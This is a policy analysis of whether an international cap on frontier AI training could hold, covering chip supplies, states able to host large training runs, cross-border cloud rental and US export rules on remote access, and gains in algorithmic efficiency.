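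AI researchers can move abroad, which makes them harder to control than lithography machines. Recent net flows between countries have been tiny compared with the number of people who stayed put. America's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from about 325 a month at its peak in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. Canada lost about seven a month and India 17, while Saudi Arabia gained three. But moves in opposite directions cancel out in these figures, which also come from years when nobody banned frontier training. A researcher whose work became illegal at home would have a much stronger reason to leave, and a frontier project probably needs only hundreds of specialists.

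I think expertise adds less to the argument than chips do. The need for expertise would slow a state that had the chips but no experienced team. It wouldn't slow China much, since China leads the world in AI publications and already has several strong developers. Expertise will also become less scarce if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### Small shares and large amounts

Percentages can mislead here, because a training run needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the world's chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. At 40% of peak speed, the current site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days, and one the size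 of Grok 4's in about six months. Both would take longer in practice, because Huawei's software wastes more of the chips' capacity and the chips are spread over several buildings, but even at half the speed the 10²⁶ FLOP run would take less than three months.

Huawei's output for 2026, though small next to Nvidia's, would in theory be enough for five simultaneous runs of Grok 4's size. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a single site (Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), citing Bloomberg), or about 80,000 H100-equivalents. One estimate puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at over 450,000. That equals only one or two leading supercomputers, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), but a dangerous project may need only one.

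Growth makes the objection stronger. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, a state that keeps a 1% share of it would go from 171,000 H100-equivalents to more than a million in two years. Even if its share halved every year, its total would still rise by 25% a year.

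Defenders of a small agreement can reply that the frontier is moving even faster. If training runs grow fivefold a year and a state's chips grow only 2.5-fold, the state falls further behind each year. A project far behind the leaders may do little harm, because the leaders have already met and dealt with the same dangers. This reply is reasonable while the race continues, but a cap holds the parties back while outsiders catch up. If the agreement does stop its members, the absolute amount of computing outside it is what matters. Better algorithms would lower the amount an outsider needs.

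A better reply is that the coalition doesn't have to let the outsiders' stock of chips grow. By Stanford's figures, world capacity rose from 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 17.1 million a year later, so about 60% of it was less than a year old. A state that lost access to new chips would keep its old ones, but its stock would stop growing and some of those chips would fail each year. The objection is therefore strongest against a coalition that limits its own training but keeps selling chips to everyone.

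A country's chips also usually belong to many companies, sit in different cities and are busy serving customers. A government that wanted 160,000 of them for one training project would have to requisition them and connect them with very fast links, and foreign intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing. This makes a sudden breakout harder for most states, but it does little to protect against a state that planned a site for this purpose from the start.

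### How long the concentration will last

For the next two years or so, the trend favors the argument. The American share of new compute has been rising, the five largest owners have been pulling ahead of everyone else, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. But part of this concentration results from export rules, and it could change quickly if governments changed them. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all exports of AI chips to China and none were smuggled. If it approved sales of one advanced Nvidia chip, the B30A, it would obtain less than four times as much.

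The outlook for the end of the decade looks less reassuring. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case for China in which the country's production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. That would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch AI emphasizes that this is only 12 to 18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028, which is the right comparison for a contest between the two companies. For a cap on training, it seems more relevant that Huawei would make about as much computing power in that one year as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

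This is an upper scenario and not a forecast, and it concerns one country with an unusual industrial base. I don't think it shows that many states will have their own supply by 2030. It does suggest that a coalition without China could rely on the supply chain for only a few years before China had enough chips of its own to defeat any fixed limit. (It arguably has enough already.)

### Which governments the argument needs

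The United States has to take part because most of the chips and their owners and designers are there. China also has to take part because it has the chips, the people and a supply of chips that others can slow but not stop. The two countries also account for nearly all the estimated computation that has gone into frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models.

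The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan do little frontier training, but their companies carry out steps in the chip supply chain that nobody else can take over soon. These governments could support a limit on training without signing it, through domestic rules on what their companies may sell. They would need some persuading. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* notes that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are now the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned. A cap on training could reduce sales in their best market.

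Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, but its diplomatic status would make it hard to include in a treaty. It isn't a member of the United Nations, most governments don't recognize it as a state, and Beijing objects to treaties that treat it as one. An agreement that needs both China and Taiwan would have to find a formula like the one at the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", or leave Taiwan's part to an arrangement with Washington.

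## Which states could host frontier-scale training outside an agreement

Suppose that the United States, China and the main chip suppliers all join. Whether a state outside could still host a forbidden run depends first on how many chips the run needs. In 100 days, at 40% of its peak speed, one H100 performs about

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 290 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ about 29,000.

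Leading developers have probably trained models with more than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4. On the forum LessWrong, *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a model that is probably Mythos 5. Both are outsiders' estimates. The first assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the chip work about twice as fast. Using 8-bit numbers would halve every chip count above.

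A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be well below the frontier. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *Model counts* projects about 30 models above it by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that a large site in Malaysia cost $17.9 billion and holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, or about $31,000 for each one, including buildings and power equipment. At that rate, a site for a 10²⁶ run costs about $900 million. Dozens of governments could find that much for something they badly wanted, so money alone doesn't limit hosting to a few states.

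### How long a new site takes

The best comparison between countries is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. It models the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries over twelve years. The model subtracts the costs of construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes from expected revenue, and discounts later income at about 6% a year. The results average two cases, one where the data center runs on on-site gas generators until it is connected to the grid and one where the owner waits for the connection.

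Chips make up about 80% of a site's capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so countries differ mainly in how soon the chips start earning revenue. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The time to first operation is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These times are generally measured from the project's announcement, so they exclude the early search for land and permits. The model assumes the site takes another year to reach full capacity.

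The baseline leaves out the war that began in February 2026 between Iran and the United States and Israel, in which Iran has attacked Gulf states. In the baseline, the UAE ranks first, about 3.5% ahead of the United States in lifetime value. In a short-war scenario, with a six-month delay, 10% higher building costs and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost, the UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States. If the war drags on, with a one-year delay, 20% higher building costs and insurance at 1%, the UAE ranks sixth, 7.8% behind the United States.

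That ranking matters a great deal to an investor, but a government that wants a forbidden project is unlikely to give it up over 7.8% of its value. Construction time matters more for an agreement, and even Germany's 42 months fit within a five-year horizon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines for countries other than the United States, because they had few comparable projects to draw on. They also assume that the builder can buy Nvidia's chips, which an agreement might prevent.

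They describe 100 megawatts as large but no longer frontier-training scale. It would still be more than enough to break a cap. With a quarter of the power going to cooling and other equipment, such a site could run recent Nvidia hardware equivalent to around 93,000 H100s. That is enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month and one the size of Grok 4's in about five months.

Some builders have moved much faster than Carnegie's averages. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reports that xAI and Nvidia built the original Colossus in 122 days. xAI brought in mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts after 13 months, and Finke notes that the fastest planned gigawatt site should take 12 months. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers*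 (2026) reports that the large projects Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

A government can waive its own permit rules, so xAI's four months may be a better guide to how fast a determined state could build than the 22 or 34 months of a commercial project. But the state would need to already have the chips and generators. Manufacturers now take two to three years or more to deliver large gas turbines, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest, has sold out through 2028. A sudden order for several hundred megawatts of generators would also be easy to notice.

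### What states plan to build

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. It puts the United States' share of the 2031 total at a bit less than 70%, China's at 15%, Europe's at just over 5% and all other countries' at about 11%. That 11% is about 40 gigawatts, which would power about 40 million H100-equivalents with today's chips, more than twice what the world had at the end of 2025.

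The forecast relies on announcements, and companies announce far more than they build. It also assumes that American firms keep selling chips abroad. Still, the plans are a fair guide to which governments want to host. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain says it is on track to build more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity despite the war, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The table lists such plans alongside Carnegie's timelines. Neither Carnegie nor Europe 2031 gives figures for Russia or Israel.

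| State | Large AI sites, running or planned | Months to first operation |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW | 22 |
| Saudi Arabia | more than 6 GW | not modeled |
| India | 5 GW | 24–40 |
| South Korea | 4 GW | 40 |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | 24–40 |
| France | about 8 GW by 2031 | 24–40 |
| United Kingdom | at least one site above 0.5 GW | 34 |
| Japan | sites of several hundred MW | not modeled |
| Malaysia | 0.47 GW running at one site | not modeled |

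### Malaysia and the Gulf

Malaysia already has enough chips for frontier-scale training at a single site in Johor. If all 584,000 H100-equivalents there worked on one job, they could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in five days and one the size of Grok 4's in 25. An Epoch AI list of the largest AI data centers at one point ranked the site fifth in the world by power, behind four in the United States. The developer cleared the land in June 2023, had two buildings running by the end of 2024 and reached full capacity around October 2026.

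But Malaysia's government doesn't own these chips, and Epoch AI could not find out who does. The buildings at such a site may not share a network, according to Epoch AI's notes on its data. Malaysia has no developer with frontier experience, and foreign companies take much of its data center capacity. *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that OpenAI will be the anchor customer of two more sites. To host a forbidden training run against the owners' wishes, the government would have to seize the site and recruit a team from abroad.

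A quieter route worries me less than it worries American officials, but the trade records are bad.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Inspectors could not rely on Malaysian customs data to count the chips in the country.

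The UAE has more of what a host needs. Its government can order state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money governments have publicly committed to their own AI, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The UAE also has a team with some experience. In 2023 an Abu Dhabi institute released Falcon 180B, which it trained on chips rented from Amazon. The training took nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

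The first 200 megawatts of the UAE's campus with American partners were due in 2026. That could power about 190,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two weeks. The full 5-gigawatt campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

All of this depends on the US government. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If those chips matched the average of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would equal nearly 2 million H100-equivalents a year. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The United States has made Gulf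 buyers wait before. The publication Transformer noted that in September 2024 Microsoft still lacked licenses for some of the parts it needed for a project with the Emirati firm G42.

The war has also shown that these sites are vulnerable to attack. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region had not fully recovered by September. Iran then published a map of the new campus. Emirati officials plan to spread later phases over several locations and may put some of them underground. They want to protect the campus from Iran, but dispersing or burying it would also make it harder for anyone to stop forbidden training by force.

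Saudi Arabia has similar advantages but is further behind. At the UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt, Humain's 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion, and the company is starting by raising $2.5 billion from investors. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a rough estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Metabrain, a model trained by the state oil company, Aramco. Aramco has therefore already exceeded a 10²⁴ limit, but it would need a run about nine times as large to reach 10²⁶.

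### American allies and India

South Korea comes closest to having its own supply of chips. Samsung makes advanced logic chips as well as memory, and local firms design AI processors. These companies still depend on Dutch machines and American software, but the machines already installed would not stop working when a treaty took effect. Yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI site operating in the country in June 2026. This is partly because of grid delays, with one transmission line due in 2019 running eight years late. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips, so the shortage of computing power may not last.

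France is the European state best placed to resist pressure. It has its own nuclear weapons, plenty of nuclear electricity, a developer (Mistral) that has trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a government that has identified sites where building can start quickly. Britain has deeper expertise, largely because Google DeepMind is based in London, but DeepMind's engineers work for an American company. Britain's public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in five days, but a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take nearly a year and a half.

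Japan and Canada have the money and the engineers, and Canada also has cheap power and a cold climate. In May 2025, Japan, Germany and France played only marginal roles in large AI clusters, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Both Japan and Canada rely on the United States for defense, and it is hard to imagine either hosting a project that it had agreed to forbid.

India would be harder to pressure. It has nuclear weapons, belongs to no alliance and refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has many engineers, although few have worked on frontier training. Its weak point is slow construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site would take 39 months if it waited for the Indian grid, and one 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai took six years from the purchase of the land. A government program had gathered about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025. These belong to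 many providers and sit in different places, so they would be hard to use together for a 10²⁶ run, even though the number seems sufficient.

### Russia and Israel

Russia has the electricity, the mathematicians and the willingness to defy the United States, but it lacks advanced chips. Western governments have banned their sale to Russia since 2022. Smugglers could plausibly bring in the few hundred needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would require tens of thousands, most likely from China, which has too few for its own developers. If China joined an agreement and enforced it, Russia probably could not host large training runs.

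Israel has excellent engineers, including thousands who work for Nvidia, and good access to American hardware. Israel-1, a supercomputer Nvidia announced there in 2023, has 2,048 H100s and could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in two weeks. Israel has also stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite decades of pressure. But it has little land or spare power for very large sites, and it depends on American arms as well as American chips.

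None of the eleven states could sustain a large program for long if suppliers refused to sell to them. Malaysia could use the hardware already there, and South Korea might make some of its own chips for a while. The other nine could host large runs only as long as a supplier allowed it.

### Splitting a run over several sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results at least every few seconds, so developers put them in one place and connect them with very fast links. Newer methods let several sites each train their own copy of the model for a while before merging the copies, so the sites exchange much less data.

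Large companies already train models across data centers linked by private networks. Google trained Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, on chips in more than one data center, and Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site to another in Wisconsin. Training runs over the public internet have been much smaller. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it improved through trial and error on computers around the world. Contributors to Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, trained 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is about half of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit and about 1/200 of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit.

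Splitting a training run across several sites reduces the need for a single big one, though it usually takes slightly more chips because some of the work is wasted. Ten sites with 2,900 H100s each could together complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and each would draw about 4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centers. This could let a state with a weak grid get around its worst bottleneck, and let several states outside the agreement pool their chips. Such a network would show up in complete records of chip sales but not in satellite images of large construction projects.

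### Data centers at sea and in orbit

A developer might also try to train outside every state's territory, but experiments with data centers at sea have been small. Microsoft sank a container of 864 servers off Scotland in 2018, retrieved it two years later and has since dropped the idea. The Chinese company Highlander runs underwater data centers off Hainan and Shanghai. *Energy & data centers*, from the news site AIAIAI.FYI, reports that the start-up Panthalassa raised $250 million in December 2026 for wave-powered floating data centers in the Pacific.

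States still have legal authority at sea. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state's own law applies in its territorial waters, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, and it controls artificial islands and most economic installations up to 200 miles out. Beyond that, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and any country's navy may board a ship that flies no flag. A floating data center therefore needs a willing flag state, much as one on land needs a willing host. Even a small state with almost no electricity grid could be the flag state, so the list of possible hosts is somewhat longer.

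Satellites have so far added little computing power for AI training. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025, and that chip would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. In May 2025, a Chinese group launched twelve computing satellites that together had about the power of a few H100s. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million.

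Nearly all the companies with serious plans to build data centers in orbit are American or Chinese, and few other countries can launch heavy payloads. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. For now, an agreement that binds the United States and China would cover almost every orbital data center anyone is likely to build.

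### How many states could do it

Under strict assumptions, a state must be able to complete a training run of Grok 4's size within about two years, with its own engineers and with chips that neither the United States and its allies nor China could withhold. Outside the United States and China, no state meets these conditions. South Korea would come closest.

Malaysia could host frontier-scale training today if it can use seized chips and hire foreign engineers. Under the same conditions, the UAE could do so once its first 200 megawatts are running. A few other states may have enough chips scattered across their territory, but gathering them into one project would be slow and easy to notice.

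Under looser assumptions, states have five years, the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and suppliers keep selling chips. All eleven states discussed here could then host training at that scale, though Russia would need China's help. So could Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Romania, where Europe 2031 expects sites above 500 megawatts, and probably Australia, Brazil and Finland, for a total of about 20. Continued chip sales account for most of the difference between zero and 20, because few of these states could assemble 29,000 advanced chips in secret.

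Counting the states that could host a training run is not much use at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a run that size needs only a few hundred chips, which fit in one room. Most governments could afford them, as could thousands of companies and quite a few individuals. Many such chips are already in universities and commercial data centers. An agreement with a limit that low would have to track small clusters almost everywhere, including in states not usually considered AI powers.

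## Renting computing power across borders

A developer can use a cluster in a permissive state without moving there. Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour or the year, and customers run them remotely. Up to three governments can therefore claim jurisdiction over a single training run: those of the state where the chips are located, the home state of the company that owns them, and the customer's home state.

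### How a rented training run works

The developer signs a contract for a block of chips, say 5,000 for three months, usually at a single site. It then sends its training data. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, take up about 60 terabytes, which can be sent in about 13 hours over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second. Images and video take up far more space. The engineers upload their code, start the run and monitor it from home, while local technicians replace hardware that fails. The software periodically saves a copy of the parameters, and the developer downloads the last copy at the end. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that copy is two terabytes and takes less than half an hour to download over the same line.

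After a training run, the developer can wipe the rented machines. An inspector who came a week later would find ordinary servers running another customer's work. Anyone enforcing a limit therefore has to detect the run while it is under way or rely on records.

### Who can see the run and who can stop it

The company that operates the data center knows the most about how customers use the hardware, because it already has billing records and basic technical data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024) think operators could probably use this information to tell a big training run from the everyday use of a finished model, and to estimate how much computation the run took. Without access to the customer's code and data, operators can't tell what the model learned from or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. So they could help a great deal in enforcing a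 cap on training compute, but much less in enforcing a ban on certain kinds of research.

A developer might also try to hide training from the operators it rents from, by splitting the work among several of them so that each sees only a part, or by making it look like ordinary use. Heim and colleagues list preventing such evasion among the unsolved problems.

Everyone else involved knows less than the operator, though the governments have more power.

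| Who | What they can see | How they can stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Host government | The building, its power use and chip imports; the operator's records if local law compels disclosure | Close or seize the site |
| Data center operator | The customer's name and payments, the kind of work and the amount | Cut the customer off |
| Chip maker | The first buyer, but often not the tenant | Refuse repairs, updates and new orders |
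| Customer's home government | The customer's offices, staff and bank transfers | Fine the company or prosecute its managers |

The chip maker is the least able of the four to stop a run once it has started. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, and a three-month run could easily finish before a lack of spare parts disrupted it.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives holding about 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. Sending the data online would have taken 18 hours on a 10-gigabit line or 74 days on an ordinary 100-megabit line, and a transfer of that size out of China might have attracted attention.

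If each server held eight H100-class chips, the company had about 2,400 chips. They could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 12 days, but a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take more than three years.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's biggest technology companies, were also training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers. The Wall Street Journal described a deal that let INF Tech, a Shanghai company, use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Each chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take all of them together about 16 months.

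Chinese companies almost certainly rent chips in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) states as fact that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides them with computing power from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The total they rent is much less certain, because Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out rented chips and no government seems to have published a count. The Malaysian and Indonesian deals were both too small to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a year, but the region has far bigger sites, and the largest Chinese developers don't disclose how much they rent.

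Megaspeed is separately accused of diverting chips into China, which would be smuggling. Singapore has confirmed that it is investigating possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps onward. Malaysia is also investigating. The distinction between renting and smuggling matters for a treaty because inspectors can use records to locate rented chips but not smuggled ones.

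### Whose law applies

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. Suppose a Shanghai company rents chips in Malaysia from a Singapore company for a training run. Malaysia could forbid the run on its territory, Singapore could forbid its company to supply the chips, and China could forbid its developer to carry out the run. Any one of these governments could stop the run if it knew about it and could punish the company concerned. The developer therefore needs all three to permit the work, ignore it or fail to notice it, so counting every permissive host country as a haven will overstate the number of havens.

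The United States also claims power over advanced chips made with American technology, wherever they are and whoever owns them, but for years it did not use it to restrict the rental of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

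American licensing rules depend on where a company has its headquarters. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS confirmed the rules also apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy advanced chips but could rent the same chips from a neighboring company without one.

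Jurisdiction over people and companies has limits too. A state can punish an owner only if it can get hold of the owner's managers or property. Companies can also change their home state. Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. And a host state may order companies on its territory to disobey foreign law. The European Union has had a "blocking statute" against certain American sanctions since 1996.

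### The American rule of November 2026

The United States closed much of the gap on November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the license. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, to keep serving them, or face export restrictions.

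Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A customer who stayed just below it could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 38 days but would need more than ten years for 10²⁶. Finishing the larger run in 100 days would take 38 blocks of that size at different sites. The rule counts data centers that share work over a network together, so an operator can't evade it by splitting one cluster into many. A customer who rented from 38 operators that didn't know about one another would be harder to catch.

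The rule is a useful model for a treaty, but it restricts customers from particular countries, whatever they plan to train, and exempts systems that recommend products or posts. A treaty's cap would have to apply to any customer whose training run was too large, including an American one. The rule is less than three weeks old, so nobody can yet say how well it works. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deals contestable.

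BIS also puts pressure on host countries. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it names as countries with a high risk of diversion. It also threatens import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system for any country that tolerates evasion. The United States in effect treats American ownership as a safeguard, since companies with American headquarters can still send chips to their own sites in the five countries without this license if the exporter files reports.

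### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule applies when someone exports a chip, resells it or changes its use, but not to renting itself. This is because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, does not explicitly address remote access, as *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, notes.

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS may license and penalize. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). BIS would still have to write the restrictions, but the bill would put them on firmer legal ground. The November rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from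 renting chips in a Virginia data center. The bill aims to bring some access of that kind under export control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

The House passed the bill and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November 2026. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. A weaker bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would only let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

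### Binding a party's own companies and citizens

Parties to a treaty on frontier AI could go further and apply their limits to their own companies and citizens abroad. Each party would forbid its companies to exceed the training limit anywhere or to rent chips to anyone who does, and forbid its citizens to work on or fund a training run above the limit. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose includes a duty not to assist restricted research.

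There is good precedent for restricting what a country's citizens do abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its parties to help anyone do what it bans, and requires each party to apply its criminal law to banned acts its citizens commit in any country. In a closer example, the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents in October 2022 from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. American staff at several Chinese companies stopped work within days. The rule worked without China's help because these workers had homes, families and careers in the United States, which could punish them.

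A researcher who wants to leave for good is harder to deter. Many of the people building frontier models in the United States are citizens of other countries. A rule based on residence would no longer bind them once they left, and one based on citizenship would bind them only if their own governments had joined. A haven could also offer them citizenship. Wide membership helps even if the additional members have no chips, because each can forbid its citizens to work on frontier models in a haven. India, which has many AI researchers, is the obvious example.

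Assistance is also hard to define. Renting out 30,000 chips plainly counts, and publishing a paper on more efficient training or teaching a course might. A broad ban would restrict a lot of harmless science, but consultants could still help under a narrow one.

### Havens or extensions of home law

On balance, when a company from a treaty member owns a data center abroad, the site extends the reach of that member's law more than it helps developers avoid it. An American company with a site in Johor has its managers, bank accounts and most of its business within reach of American courts, and it would risk all of that by breaking the law for one customer. Chinese developers could lawfully rent American chips in Southeast Asia because the United States had chosen not to forbid it. A treaty could close that gap by covering every site that a member's companies own or operate.

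The host country still has some power over the site. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings on August 3, 2026, begins a project on this subject. The paper sets out questions, with findings due over the following nine months. The project focuses on American security and has funding from Google's charitable arm. One concern is that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. Another is that a country that relies on data centers abroad gives their hosts leverage that would be difficult to escape. A host could use this leverage to resist a treaty as well as to bargain over trade. But it would find it harder to complete a training run without the foreign owner's engineers than to threaten the owner.

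Brookings expects the risks to differ between sites that large American cloud companies operate and those that foreign companies operate. This distinction also matters for a treaty. If an Emirati company owns chips in the UAE, the UAE is both the owner's home country and the host country, so if it stays outside the treaty, neither home nor host law forbids the run. The treaty's parties can then act only through the customer or the supply of chips. Undisclosed ownership is a separate problem, because a government cannot enforce its law against an owner it cannot identify. Epoch AI could not find out who owns the chips at Malaysia's largest site.

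If rules bind only some chip owners, customers would also move to the others. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight through cloud companies depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with laxer rules. They also warn that American providers could lose foreign customers because of such oversight. How much work could move depends on how many chips are held by owners not bound by the rules. Including the home states of the large cloud companies in an agreement would therefore matter more than including every country where those companies build data centers.

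## How better algorithms shorten the time before others catch up

A haven needs fewer chips as algorithmic efficiency improves, that is, as developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. If a new method gives the same test scores with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. A 100-day training run that needed 29,000 H100s would then need fewer than 10,000.

Some of the gain comes from better data rather than from algorithms in the narrow sense. Developers choose training text more carefully and use strong models to write practice material for new ones. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" because he suspects that most of the gain comes from better data.

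### Measuring the gain

To estimate how fast algorithms improve, researchers need to know how much compute developers used to train each of many models, how well each model scores and when it came out. The simplest method is to pick a score, list the models that reached it and see how quickly the compute used to train them falls over time. Researchers can also fit one equation to all the models, which uses more of the data but gives misleading results if the equation is wrong.

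The standard historical figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8-fold a year, which people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

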